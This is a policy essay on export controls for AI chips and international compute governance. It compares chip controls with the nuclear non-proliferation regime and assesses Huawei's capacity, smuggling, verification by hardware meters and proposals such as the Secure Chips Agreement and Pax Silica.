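Most countries without nuclear weapons have never tried to get them, and suppliers' refusals cannot explain why. Volpe (2015) observes in *Proliferation Persuasion* that only a handful of states have ever acquired the technology to make bomb material, and that for five decades most of those states have put off building weapons or decided against it. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, for example, all enrich uranium but have not built nuclear weapons.

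Security guarantees are one reason Japan and Germany have not built nuclear weapons. Both live near nuclear-armed rivals, and the United States has promised to defend them. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in a 2014 statistical study that states with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek weapons of their own. A guarantee also gives the protector leverage, because it can threaten to withdraw its protection. When Washington pressed South Korea to drop its French reprocessing plant, the alliance mattered at least as much as any export rule.

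Argentina and Brazil never built nuclear weapons, even though supply controls failed to keep enrichment technology from them. Both learned to enrich uranium during the 1980s in plants closed to international inspectors. But elected governments replaced their military rulers, the rivalry between the two countries faded, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities.

If most countries without nuclear weapons simply don't want them, supply controls matter for only perhaps a dozen countries. Those are the countries that other governments worry about, though, and supply controls work together with efforts to reduce demand. Brazil's civilian leaders were able to wind down a weapons programme before it produced an arsenal, partly because the country's engineers had needed so long.

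### The Soviet lag in microelectronics

A CIA white paper of 1985 gives a rare official estimate of how much the Soviet Union gained from leaks in the embargo on the Soviet bloc. It put the American lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years a decade later, and attributed much of the change to Western equipment that the Soviet Union had bought illegally or stolen. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a lead of 11 years means about 45 times as many transistors per chip, and a lead of five years about six times as many. The American government was arguing for stricter controls when it published the paper, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage, but it could also draw on Soviet documents that a KGB officer had passed to France.

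As *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes, CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. But after a decade of successful espionage, the Soviet Union was still several years behind, and it found chips much harder to mass-produce than to copy. East Germany had the same difficulty. It spent heavily on a one-megabit memory chip and presented samples in 1988, but never produced the chip in volume.

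In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller attributes most of the Soviet lag in chipmaking to the Soviet system itself. Officials ordered engineers to copy American chips, so by the time a copy worked, the Americans had newer ones. Soviet chipmakers sold mainly to the armed forces and had no mass consumer market to pay for better factories. They also lacked the network of specialised foreign suppliers that American and Japanese firms relied on.

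Central planning was probably the larger obstacle, since the Soviet Union also lagged in many goods that nobody embargoed. But the embargo helped cause the isolation that Miller describes. A Soviet plant with stolen machines had no manufacturer to call when one broke. China has the commercial customers that Soviet industry lacked, and it had years of open access to foreign suppliers, so its current lag is better evidence of what controls can do.

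### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates, in a study updated in September 2026, that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Their total computing power would equal that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million.

Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI's central estimate divides Huawei's 2026 production by where the memory comes from.

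| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled before 2026 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Foreign memory therefore goes into about a third of the chips, and these supply roughly two-fifths of the computing power. Much of this memory was legal when China bought it. Chinese firms imported some 13 million stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. The smuggling figures are much less certain. Epoch AI infers them partly from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls the result speculative.

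The other constraint is the quality of the factories. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC does with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, also falls steeply as chips get bigger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips usable.

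This probably explains why Huawei's new Ascend 950 is less powerful than its 2025 model, the Ascend 910C. The 910C contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which came from TSMC. Huawei had obtained the wafers in 2024 by hiding that it was the customer. For the 950, Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, in China, and uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, which are easier to manufacture but provide less computing power. On Epoch AI's measure, the 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's computing power and the 950 about half.

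Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Nvidia's total computing output is therefore nearly 200 times what Huawei can produce with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. By 2028 Nvidia's lead should shrink to 11 times in memory but grow to 9 times in computing per gigabyte, for a combined lead of about 100 times. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got at home, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

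These forecasts depend on outside estimates of how many wafers Chinese memory makers will start processing, and on guesses about chips that Nvidia has not finished designing. They also leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors and Google's large production of its own chips. Still, even if the forecasts were off severalfold, Huawei would be far behind until at least 2028.

### Total computing capacity and the Horinger site

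Estimates of China's total computing capacity vary with what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a later analysis, based on customs records, which found that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share by number of chips was about 18%, according to SunMedia (2026), a Taiwanese news service, so the average chip in China is much weaker than the average elsewhere.

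Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the total at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is more than Huawei's output for the year, so the American rule of November 2026 on remote access may be as important as any control on chipmaking.

A Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia shows the difference in scale. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the chips inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips the company had installed. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour showed that three of the four finished AI buildings were running.

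Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger campus in China holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two other Chinese sites seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

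A report about another site seems to conflict with this. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished building a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips, and had switched on part of it. Horinger uses 170 megawatts. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, a full one-gigawatt site would hold nearly 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei is expected to make this year. The report relies on one anonymous source, and most of the building may still be empty.

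Export controls explain only part of the gap, because American companies also have far more money. Brookings says that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Yet Chinese companies would evidently buy more chips if they could. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot fill its orders at home.

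### The gap between leading models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones in performance than Chinese computing capacity is to American capacity. One common measure of performance is Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023, and that the gap had nearly closed by March 2026. On this kind of scale, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons.

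Other measures moved the same way. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

These percentages are hard to interpret. When most models answer most questions on a test correctly, a small difference in scores can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks, and public rankings leave out models that companies have not released. The gap looks wider when measured in time. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says the American lead was three to six months until recently and expects it to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives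 nine months as the upper figure.

Parekh attributes the earlier narrow gap to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies and officials moved against all three in November 2026. If the gap grows over the next year, that would suggest these leaks were a large part of why it had been narrow. If it stays the same, efficient design probably mattered more, as Bloomberg's analysts believe.

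A lag of a few months is a modest result for a control that denies China so much computing power. But rankings of individual models do not measure how many people can use a model or how many experiments a laboratory can run at once, both of which also depend on computing power.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, and so create the industry they were meant to prevent. If the critics are right, Chinese production should have grown faster than it would have without the controls, buyers should be switching to Chinese chips and staying with them, and the technical gap should be narrowing.

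There is good evidence that Chinese companies are switching to domestic chips. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, after official Nvidia exports paused. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Each large project of this kind exposes faults in Huawei's software that its engineers can fix, and Epoch AI considers this one way controls could help Huawei improve faster than its published plans suggest.

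Much of the switching to Chinese chips is reluctant, though. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train one of its models on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive maintained in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs. That claim is inconsistent with Huawei turning away foreign customers for lack of supply.

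The gap in specified performance between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is widening. Nvidia's best chip in 2026 does nearly seven times as much low-precision arithmetic as Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 next year.

Controls have changed what Chinese engineers work on. Huawei cannot buy the machines to make transistors smaller, so it plans to stack layers of circuits instead. The present controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding two layers. China's share of sales at BESI, the Dutch firm that leads in one kind of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced circuits.

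Other causes would also have pushed China toward self-sufficiency. Beijing set its targets for domestic chipmaking years before 2022, and it limits imports of Nvidia's chips even when Washington allows them. Worldwide demand for AI would have raised Huawei's sales under any policy. So the controls probably strengthened an existing drive for self-sufficiency while making self-sufficiency harder to achieve.

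The policy question is whether the extra effort could outweigh the denied imports. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, allows a rough test. It projects the ratio of the computing power the United States will have in 2030 to the computing power Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad.

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows fast |
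|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with regulated remote access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave a larger American lead whether Chinese growth is slow or fast. If the critics are entirely right that strict controls turn slow growth into fast growth, the choice is between looser controls with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and the American lead is fivefold in both cases. On these figures, the self-sufficiency effect could at most cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030.

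After 2030, export controls would have much less effect on a China with a large chip industry of its own than on one that still bought from Nvidia. Strict controls could also be counterproductive if they made Chinese production grow faster than in Rhodium Group's optimistic case. But the Council on Foreign Relations warns that allowing exports carries a more immediate risk. It estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have provided more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

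## How far the nuclear comparison carries

Proposals to control AI chips internationally often take the nuclear record as their model. A few countries held the technology for making bomb material, they agreed to sell it only on conditions, and few other countries built the bomb. A few countries now hold the technology for making AI chips, so perhaps they can do the same. The argument depends on six premises:

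1. Few suppliers can provide the item.
2. Buyers cannot easily replace it.
3. Suppliers agree on the harm they want to prevent.
4. Buyers gain something by accepting limits.
5. Other governments can detect a breach.
6. The main target is not itself a major supplier.

All six held at least partly for nuclear technology. Chip supply is more concentrated than the nuclear trade was, which helps, but most of the other differences make chips harder to control.

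### Few suppliers, many substitutes

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each item on the NSG's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. If each manufacturer had a 2% chance of selling to a forbidden buyer in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such sale that year would be about 6% with three manufacturers and about 70% with 59.

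The advantage of chip controls is smaller than counts of manufacturers suggest, because manufacturers in one country answer to the same government and don't decide independently. The nuclear figures also describe industrial goods such as pumps and inverters. Far fewer countries could sell a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant, and seven governments were enough to start the London talks in 1975. But nothing in the nuclear trade resembled EUV lithography, where a single government can block supply by refusing exports.

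Substitutes are a bigger problem for chip controls than for nuclear controls. A nuclear weapon needs a roughly fixed amount of material. Better design can reduce it somewhat, but a country with a tenth of the uranium it needs cannot make up the rest with software. AI developers can come close to making up for missing chips this way, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. If the requirement halves every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's present model in a little over three years. If it falls to a sixth every year, this takes less than 16 months. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide limit on large training runs, but accept that progress in algorithms would soon make any fixed limit obsolete.

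Chips lose their value faster than nuclear equipment. Belfield points out that companies have to keep buying new generations to stay competitive, so a cut-off eventually hurts even a buyer with a large stockpile. Pakistan's centrifuges, by contrast, did not become useless when Urenco designed better ones. Obsolescence does less to strengthen export controls on the machines that make chips, because the immersion lithography machines that China stockpiled can keep producing for years if somebody maintains them.

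### What suppliers think they are preventing

The United States and the Soviet Union aimed missiles at each other but still agreed that no more countries should get nuclear weapons. France disliked the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it didn't want more nuclear states either. Suppliers argued mainly about which export conditions would prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and who would lose business.

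The countries that supply chip technology disagree about the danger China poses. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, compares their positions. The United States regards China as its main rival. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking China and about being drawn into a war. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat. James Lewis writes in an article for CEPA that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that recent American treatment of NATO has made European governments suspicious of Washington too.

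Lewis also doubts that advanced chips matter much for military power, since chips about a decade behind the leading edge are good enough for modern weapons. If he is right, a government that worries only about China's missiles and aircraft gains little by withholding the newest chips. His point applies less to fears about what AI systems themselves could do, such as finding flaws in other countries' computer networks, because the most capable systems need advanced chips.

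Officials can also draw a clearer line for uranium than for AI chips, because very few civilian users need anything near weapons-grade enrichment. The same AI chip can run a customer service program or help design a weapon, so suppliers that agree on which uses are dangerous can still disagree about which sales to refuse.

### What buyers get in return

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the treaty got a right to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours had given up weapons too. For many, that assurance was probably worth more than the technology. The bargain was unequal, and the nuclear powers have been slow to keep their promise to disarm, but most governments found joining better than staying outside.

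American chip controls offer China no bargain comparable to the one behind nuclear non-proliferation. Washington has licensed some sales as part of wider trade deals, but it has not said which commitments on AI would earn China regular access. China therefore has a strong incentive to evade the controls and no reason to help enforce them. Countries such as Malaysia have more reason to help, because they can hope for easier access to chips if they police re-exports.

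Suppliers could change this by offering conditional access. They would still face the complaint developing countries have made about the nuclear rules, which is that those who already have the technology decide who else may have it. Belfield expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent limits on their purchases. The five recognised nuclear powers at least promised to negotiate about their own arsenals, whereas no government with leading AI companies has made a similar promise about their computing power.

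### Detecting a breach

Chips are easy to count at the factory but hard to track after resale. A buyer can also break an agreement without moving or altering the chips, a problem that nuclear inspectors rarely face. For example, a data centre can run a permitted program one week and a forbidden training run the next on the same hardware.

Cloud companies can partly tell these jobs apart by their use of power, network and processor. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Honest customers would also trigger false alarms. Suppose 1% of jobs are large training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both training runs and other jobs. Out of 10,000 jobs, it flags 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 of the other 9,900, so about five alarms in six are false. Inspectors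 could follow them up at a few large sites, but hardly across a whole industry.

Research on better algorithms is harder still to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But testing an idea at full scale takes much more equipment, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. An inspector who missed the invention could therefore still detect its most important use.

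### A target that is also a supplier

The countries that nuclear suppliers worried about most, such as India, Pakistan, Iraq and South Korea, mainly bought nuclear technology. None of them could stop a French or American industry by withholding something in return. The Soviet Union could have wrecked any agreement by selling freely, but it belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group from the start, and China joined in 2004.

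Chip controls target China, which is a major supplier of minerals and basic chips that the controlling countries need and the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's members depended far less on trade with the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno quote the chairman of SK Hynix on the prospect of losing the Chinese market: "We won't be able to recover." They also report that China has threatened to cut South Korea off from certain rare earths if Korean firms use them in equipment for American military contractors.

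China can also become an alternative supplier. Once Huawei makes enough AI chips to sell abroad, a country that dislikes American conditions will be able to buy from Huawei instead. The chip trade will then look more like the nuclear trade of the 1950s, when buyers could play the superpowers against each other.

### Keeping a rival behind or limiting dangerous AI

Some supporters of chip controls want to keep China behind the United States and its allies. Others want to stop anyone, including American companies, from building AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

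CoCom's members wanted the Soviet Union to fall behind, so the Soviet Union could not be a member, and they needed cooperation only from countries that made strategic goods. The NSG tried to stop any more states from getting nuclear weapons, whichever side they were on. Its guidelines never applied to sales to the recognised nuclear powers, so the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate without either accepting a disadvantage against the other. A government that wants to deny chips to China should therefore expect difficulties like CoCom's, and the NSG is a poor guide to its chances of success.

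The NSG is a better but incomplete model for limiting dangerous AI. Nuclear powers asked other countries to forgo weapons that they kept themselves. A limit on dangerous AI would have to bind the United States and China first, since their companies are the closest to building it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want technical caps on training, a worldwide chip registry and limits on chip production, all applying to the leading countries too. Scher argues that even under these controls, progress would continue through better algorithms and data, so an agreement to halt development would also have to restrict research.

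Smuggling that is tolerable when the aim is to keep China behind the United States can still defeat a worldwide limit on training runs. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and developers might use 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, which Belfield describes as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny of a training run. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the computing power smuggled by the end of 2025 would equip 66 such clusters. China would still be well behind the United States in total computing power, but a worldwide limit of 10^26 operations would already have failed.

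Policies for the two aims can also conflict. Strict denial gives China more reason to build a chip industry that no foreign registry covers. Selling China monitored chips would make its AI development easier to observe, but the United States would give up part of its lead.

### Could China join?

China could in principle join an agreement on dangerous AI, though not a body that exists to keep it behind. It made a similar move in 1992, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after condemning the treaty as discriminatory for more than two decades. The treaty recognised China as one of the five nuclear powers, so China could join without giving up its weapons.

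Belfield sees three obstacles to including China in an international AI agency: general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and allied fears of espionage. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. The chip controls are then both an obstacle to the wider agreement and a possible source of leverage, since China would probably ask for relief from them before letting inspectors into its data centres.

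Beijing's public statements are compatible with an agreement but don't commit China to one. In November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and urged countries to work together on its governance, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report. The spokesperson was objecting to an American-led partnership, and such statements require no concessions. A better test for both China and the United States would be whether they accepted a limit that bound both countries' companies equally and let foreigners check compliance.

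The two sides might begin without inspections. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. Satellites can also find large data centres, but a photograph does not show what the chips inside are computing, whereas a missile silo has only one purpose.

### Four proposed institutions

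Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would do for chips what the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear material. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) want a successor to CoCom with a much wider purpose. Just Security recommends a smaller group that would begin with chipmaking equipment. Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain partnership, already exists.

| Institution | Members | Obligations | Inducements | Enforcement |
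|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing allies first, then any state that meets the standards | Regulate advanced AI, track chips, and refuse large sales to states that do not comply | Access to the newest chips | An international agency checks compliance; members cut off violators |
| CoCom successor | "Techno-democracies" in North America, Europe and the Pacific | Pass laws allowing controls on particular countries, buyers and uses; align licensing and fund it properly | Easier trade among members; relief from most American extraterritorial rules | Each member's own law, with joint enforcement efforts |
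| Equipment suppliers' group | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | Adopt common controls on chipmaking tools, and later on other parts of the supply chain | Trade agreements with better access to the American market | National law, with the MATCH Act as a threat against hold-outs |
| Pax Silica | Seven founders in 2025, more since; ten governments signed its latest declaration | Cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology | Investment, including a proposed $250 million American fund | None that binds members |

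Only Belfield's agreement could help limit dangerous AI everywhere, because only it offers China a way to join. The others mainly serve to keep China behind or to make their members less dependent on it.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan starts with a registry. Every advanced AI chip would get a unique identity, and its maker and later owners would report each transfer. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with. Suppliers would then add random audits and, later, security features on the chips. In the last stage, members would refuse large shipments to any country that an international AI agency had not found compliant.

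The agreement would cover very few products. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Governments with their own AI rules would also have a reason to enforce the agreement, to stop developers from escaping those rules by moving to a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven.

But the agency that would certify countries does not exist. The nuclear equivalent took more than a decade to develop, since the IAEA opened in 1957 and its model agreement for comprehensive inspections dates from the early 1970s. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found relatively little chip smuggling. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, which undermines that judgement but strengthens the case for a registry.

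The threat to cut off a violator is also weaker in practice than in theory. It works best on a country that has no chip industry and depends on imports, such as the United Arab Emirates. It works less well on China, which has already lost most of its access and has spent years preparing to do without it.

### Chips that enforce their own conditions

At present, a supplier can sell a chip or refuse to sell it, but has little control over it after the sale. Security features built into the chip could allow suppliers to sell it on conditions that they or an international body could keep checking. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one approach, in which a second, smaller processor sits beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure, monitors the chip's activity, and can report on it or block it.

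Such a processor could ration computing by counting a chip's operations and stopping the chip when its licence ran out, unless inspectors had approved a new one. An H100 used at 40% of its capacity performs about 10^21 operations a month, so a licence for that many would last about a month. A training run of 10^26 operations would use up 100,000 of these licences, so nobody could complete it without the licensing body noticing.

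Conditional access of this kind would in one respect be stronger than nuclear safeguards. A government that expels the IAEA's inspectors keeps its plutonium, but its chip licences would expire within weeks if it expelled the inspectors of a chip agreement.

That is also why a rival would hesitate to buy the chips. China would want to be sure that Washington could not switch off its data centres during a crisis, and the United States would want to be sure that Chinese engineers had not disabled the counter. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the system together, or that each could supply its own security processor for every chip. With two processors, the chip would work only if both produced the same result, so neither side could cheat alone. They think this might raise the cost of the security features from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which buyers could probably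 afford.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, testing at that rate would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance would be 95% for 3,000 chips but under 10% for 100. Sampling therefore protects well against a large secret cluster but poorly against the theft of a single powerful model, which might take only one compromised device.

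Much of the technology remains unproven. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's internal software could probably falsify them. Nobody has shown that a sealed enclosure can resist a government laboratory with months to work on it. Engineers don't know how much a chip would slow down if a security processor had to examine everything going in and out.

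Chips may not need to resist tampering perfectly. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear equipment. But this requires regular access to the chips, so the political problem of getting inspectors into the building remains.

Timing is another difficulty, because suppliers have the most leverage over chip design now, but chips with reliable meters would take years to develop and spread. Millions of chips without meters would still be in use, and governments would have to register those or wait for them to wear out. Meanwhile, China is building its own industry, and an agreement would cover Huawei's chips only if China put the same meters in them.

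### Would a formal body make cooperation worse?

Wolf and Weinstein published their proposal in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Allied governments had just changed their laws to restrict exports to Russia, after saying for years that they lacked the authority to go beyond the agreed lists. Wolf and Weinstein proposed making that cooperation permanent before the urgency faded. Members would begin with Russia, then agree on common controls for unlisted goods bound for military users in China and other countries under arms embargoes. Later they could deal with China's efforts to dominate key technologies, with human rights abuses and with supply chain security.

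Lind and Mastanduno advise Washington against creating a formal body because it would make each member choose publicly between the United States and China, or at least appear to. Even in 1949, when the Soviet threat was more serious and trade with the Soviet bloc mattered less, many governments joined CoCom only because it was informal and almost secret. A country such as South Korea might decline to join a formal body, and the United States would then feel pressure to punish it. They also expect that Washington would use a permanent body to pursue wider foreign policy goals. Allies agree most readily on controlling goods with direct military uses, so adding human rights and supply chains would weaken their support for the controls they already accept.

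The best reply draws on Lind and Mastanduno's own account of current export controls. They point out that CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, while American officials now negotiate with one government at a time. The resulting delays let Chinese firms stockpile equipment, and the national rules still differ. A standing group could have announced the Dutch, Japanese and American controls of 2022 and 2023 on the same day.

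A group whose members had to consent to new controls could also restrain the United States. CoCom's other members refused many of the additions Washington wanted. When allies negotiate separately, each faces American pressure alone, and Washington can extend its own rules without anyone's consent. The danger that controls will keep expanding is real, but it may be greater without a common body.

This reply is a stronger argument for a small, quiet group than for Wolf and Weinstein's proposal. Six governments that discuss only chipmaking equipment could meet regularly without a treaty, a public list of enemies or a mandate on human rights. Informality would also make it easier to include Taiwan, which none of the other five recognises as a state. South Korea might still refuse, but it would have less to fear from attending technical meetings than from signing a charter aimed at China.

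### The equipment suppliers' group

Just Security's proposal comes close to this. It starts from the STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026. The bill would require the State Department to seek common objectives with allies across the chip supply chain, whereas the MATCH Act would threaten allies that did not comply.

Just Security argues that common rules would also protect companies from China's new law on foreign jurisdiction. Since April 2026, China has been able to forbid firms operating there from obeying extraterritorial rules it considers improper, so ASML could break Chinese law by following an American order. If the Netherlands imposed the same restriction under Dutch law, the United States would not need to apply its own, and China would lose that legal ground for punishing ASML. China could still retaliate in other ways, as its 2023 restrictions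 on gallium and germanium showed.

Even a group this small could disagree about what to control. The STRIDE Act covers chemicals such as photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use in lithography. Japan is a major exporter of chipmaking chemicals, and Lind and Mastanduno report that it balked when Washington asked it to control them. Limiting the group's controls to machines would make it easier for China to get materials, but Japan would be more likely to keep supporting the group.

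### Pax Silica in December 2026

Pax Silica has many members but few obligations. The United States founded it on 12 December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten more countries joined in one week of June 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU that month, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration that favoured promoting AI over regulating it strictly, which makes the partnership an unlikely starting point for limiting dangerous AI.

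On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on technology security. It mentions economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers but does not name China. 凤凰网 notes that it creates neither a common control list nor legally binding joint restrictions on exports to China.

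Given who signed, the partnership may be more useful for tracking shipments than for agreeing what to withhold. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, and both import large numbers of chips that smugglers could divert. Taiwan, which makes most of the leading AI chips, did not sign. The Netherlands did not sign that day either, although the *Financial Times*, as relayed by 凤凰网, expected it, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to follow within the week. Some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and would limit their freedom to set their own technology policy.

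The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had provided or the department had spent. Even fully funded, it would equal about 2% of ASML's 2024 sales to China, too little to compensate allies for a serious new restriction. A further $50 million would pay for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, although most of the chip-smuggling routes that investigators have described run through Asia.

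China has treated the declaration as hostile anyway. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The signatories have therefore drawn some of the hostility that Lind and Mastanduno expect a formal regime to provoke, although they have not yet agreed to restrict any exports.
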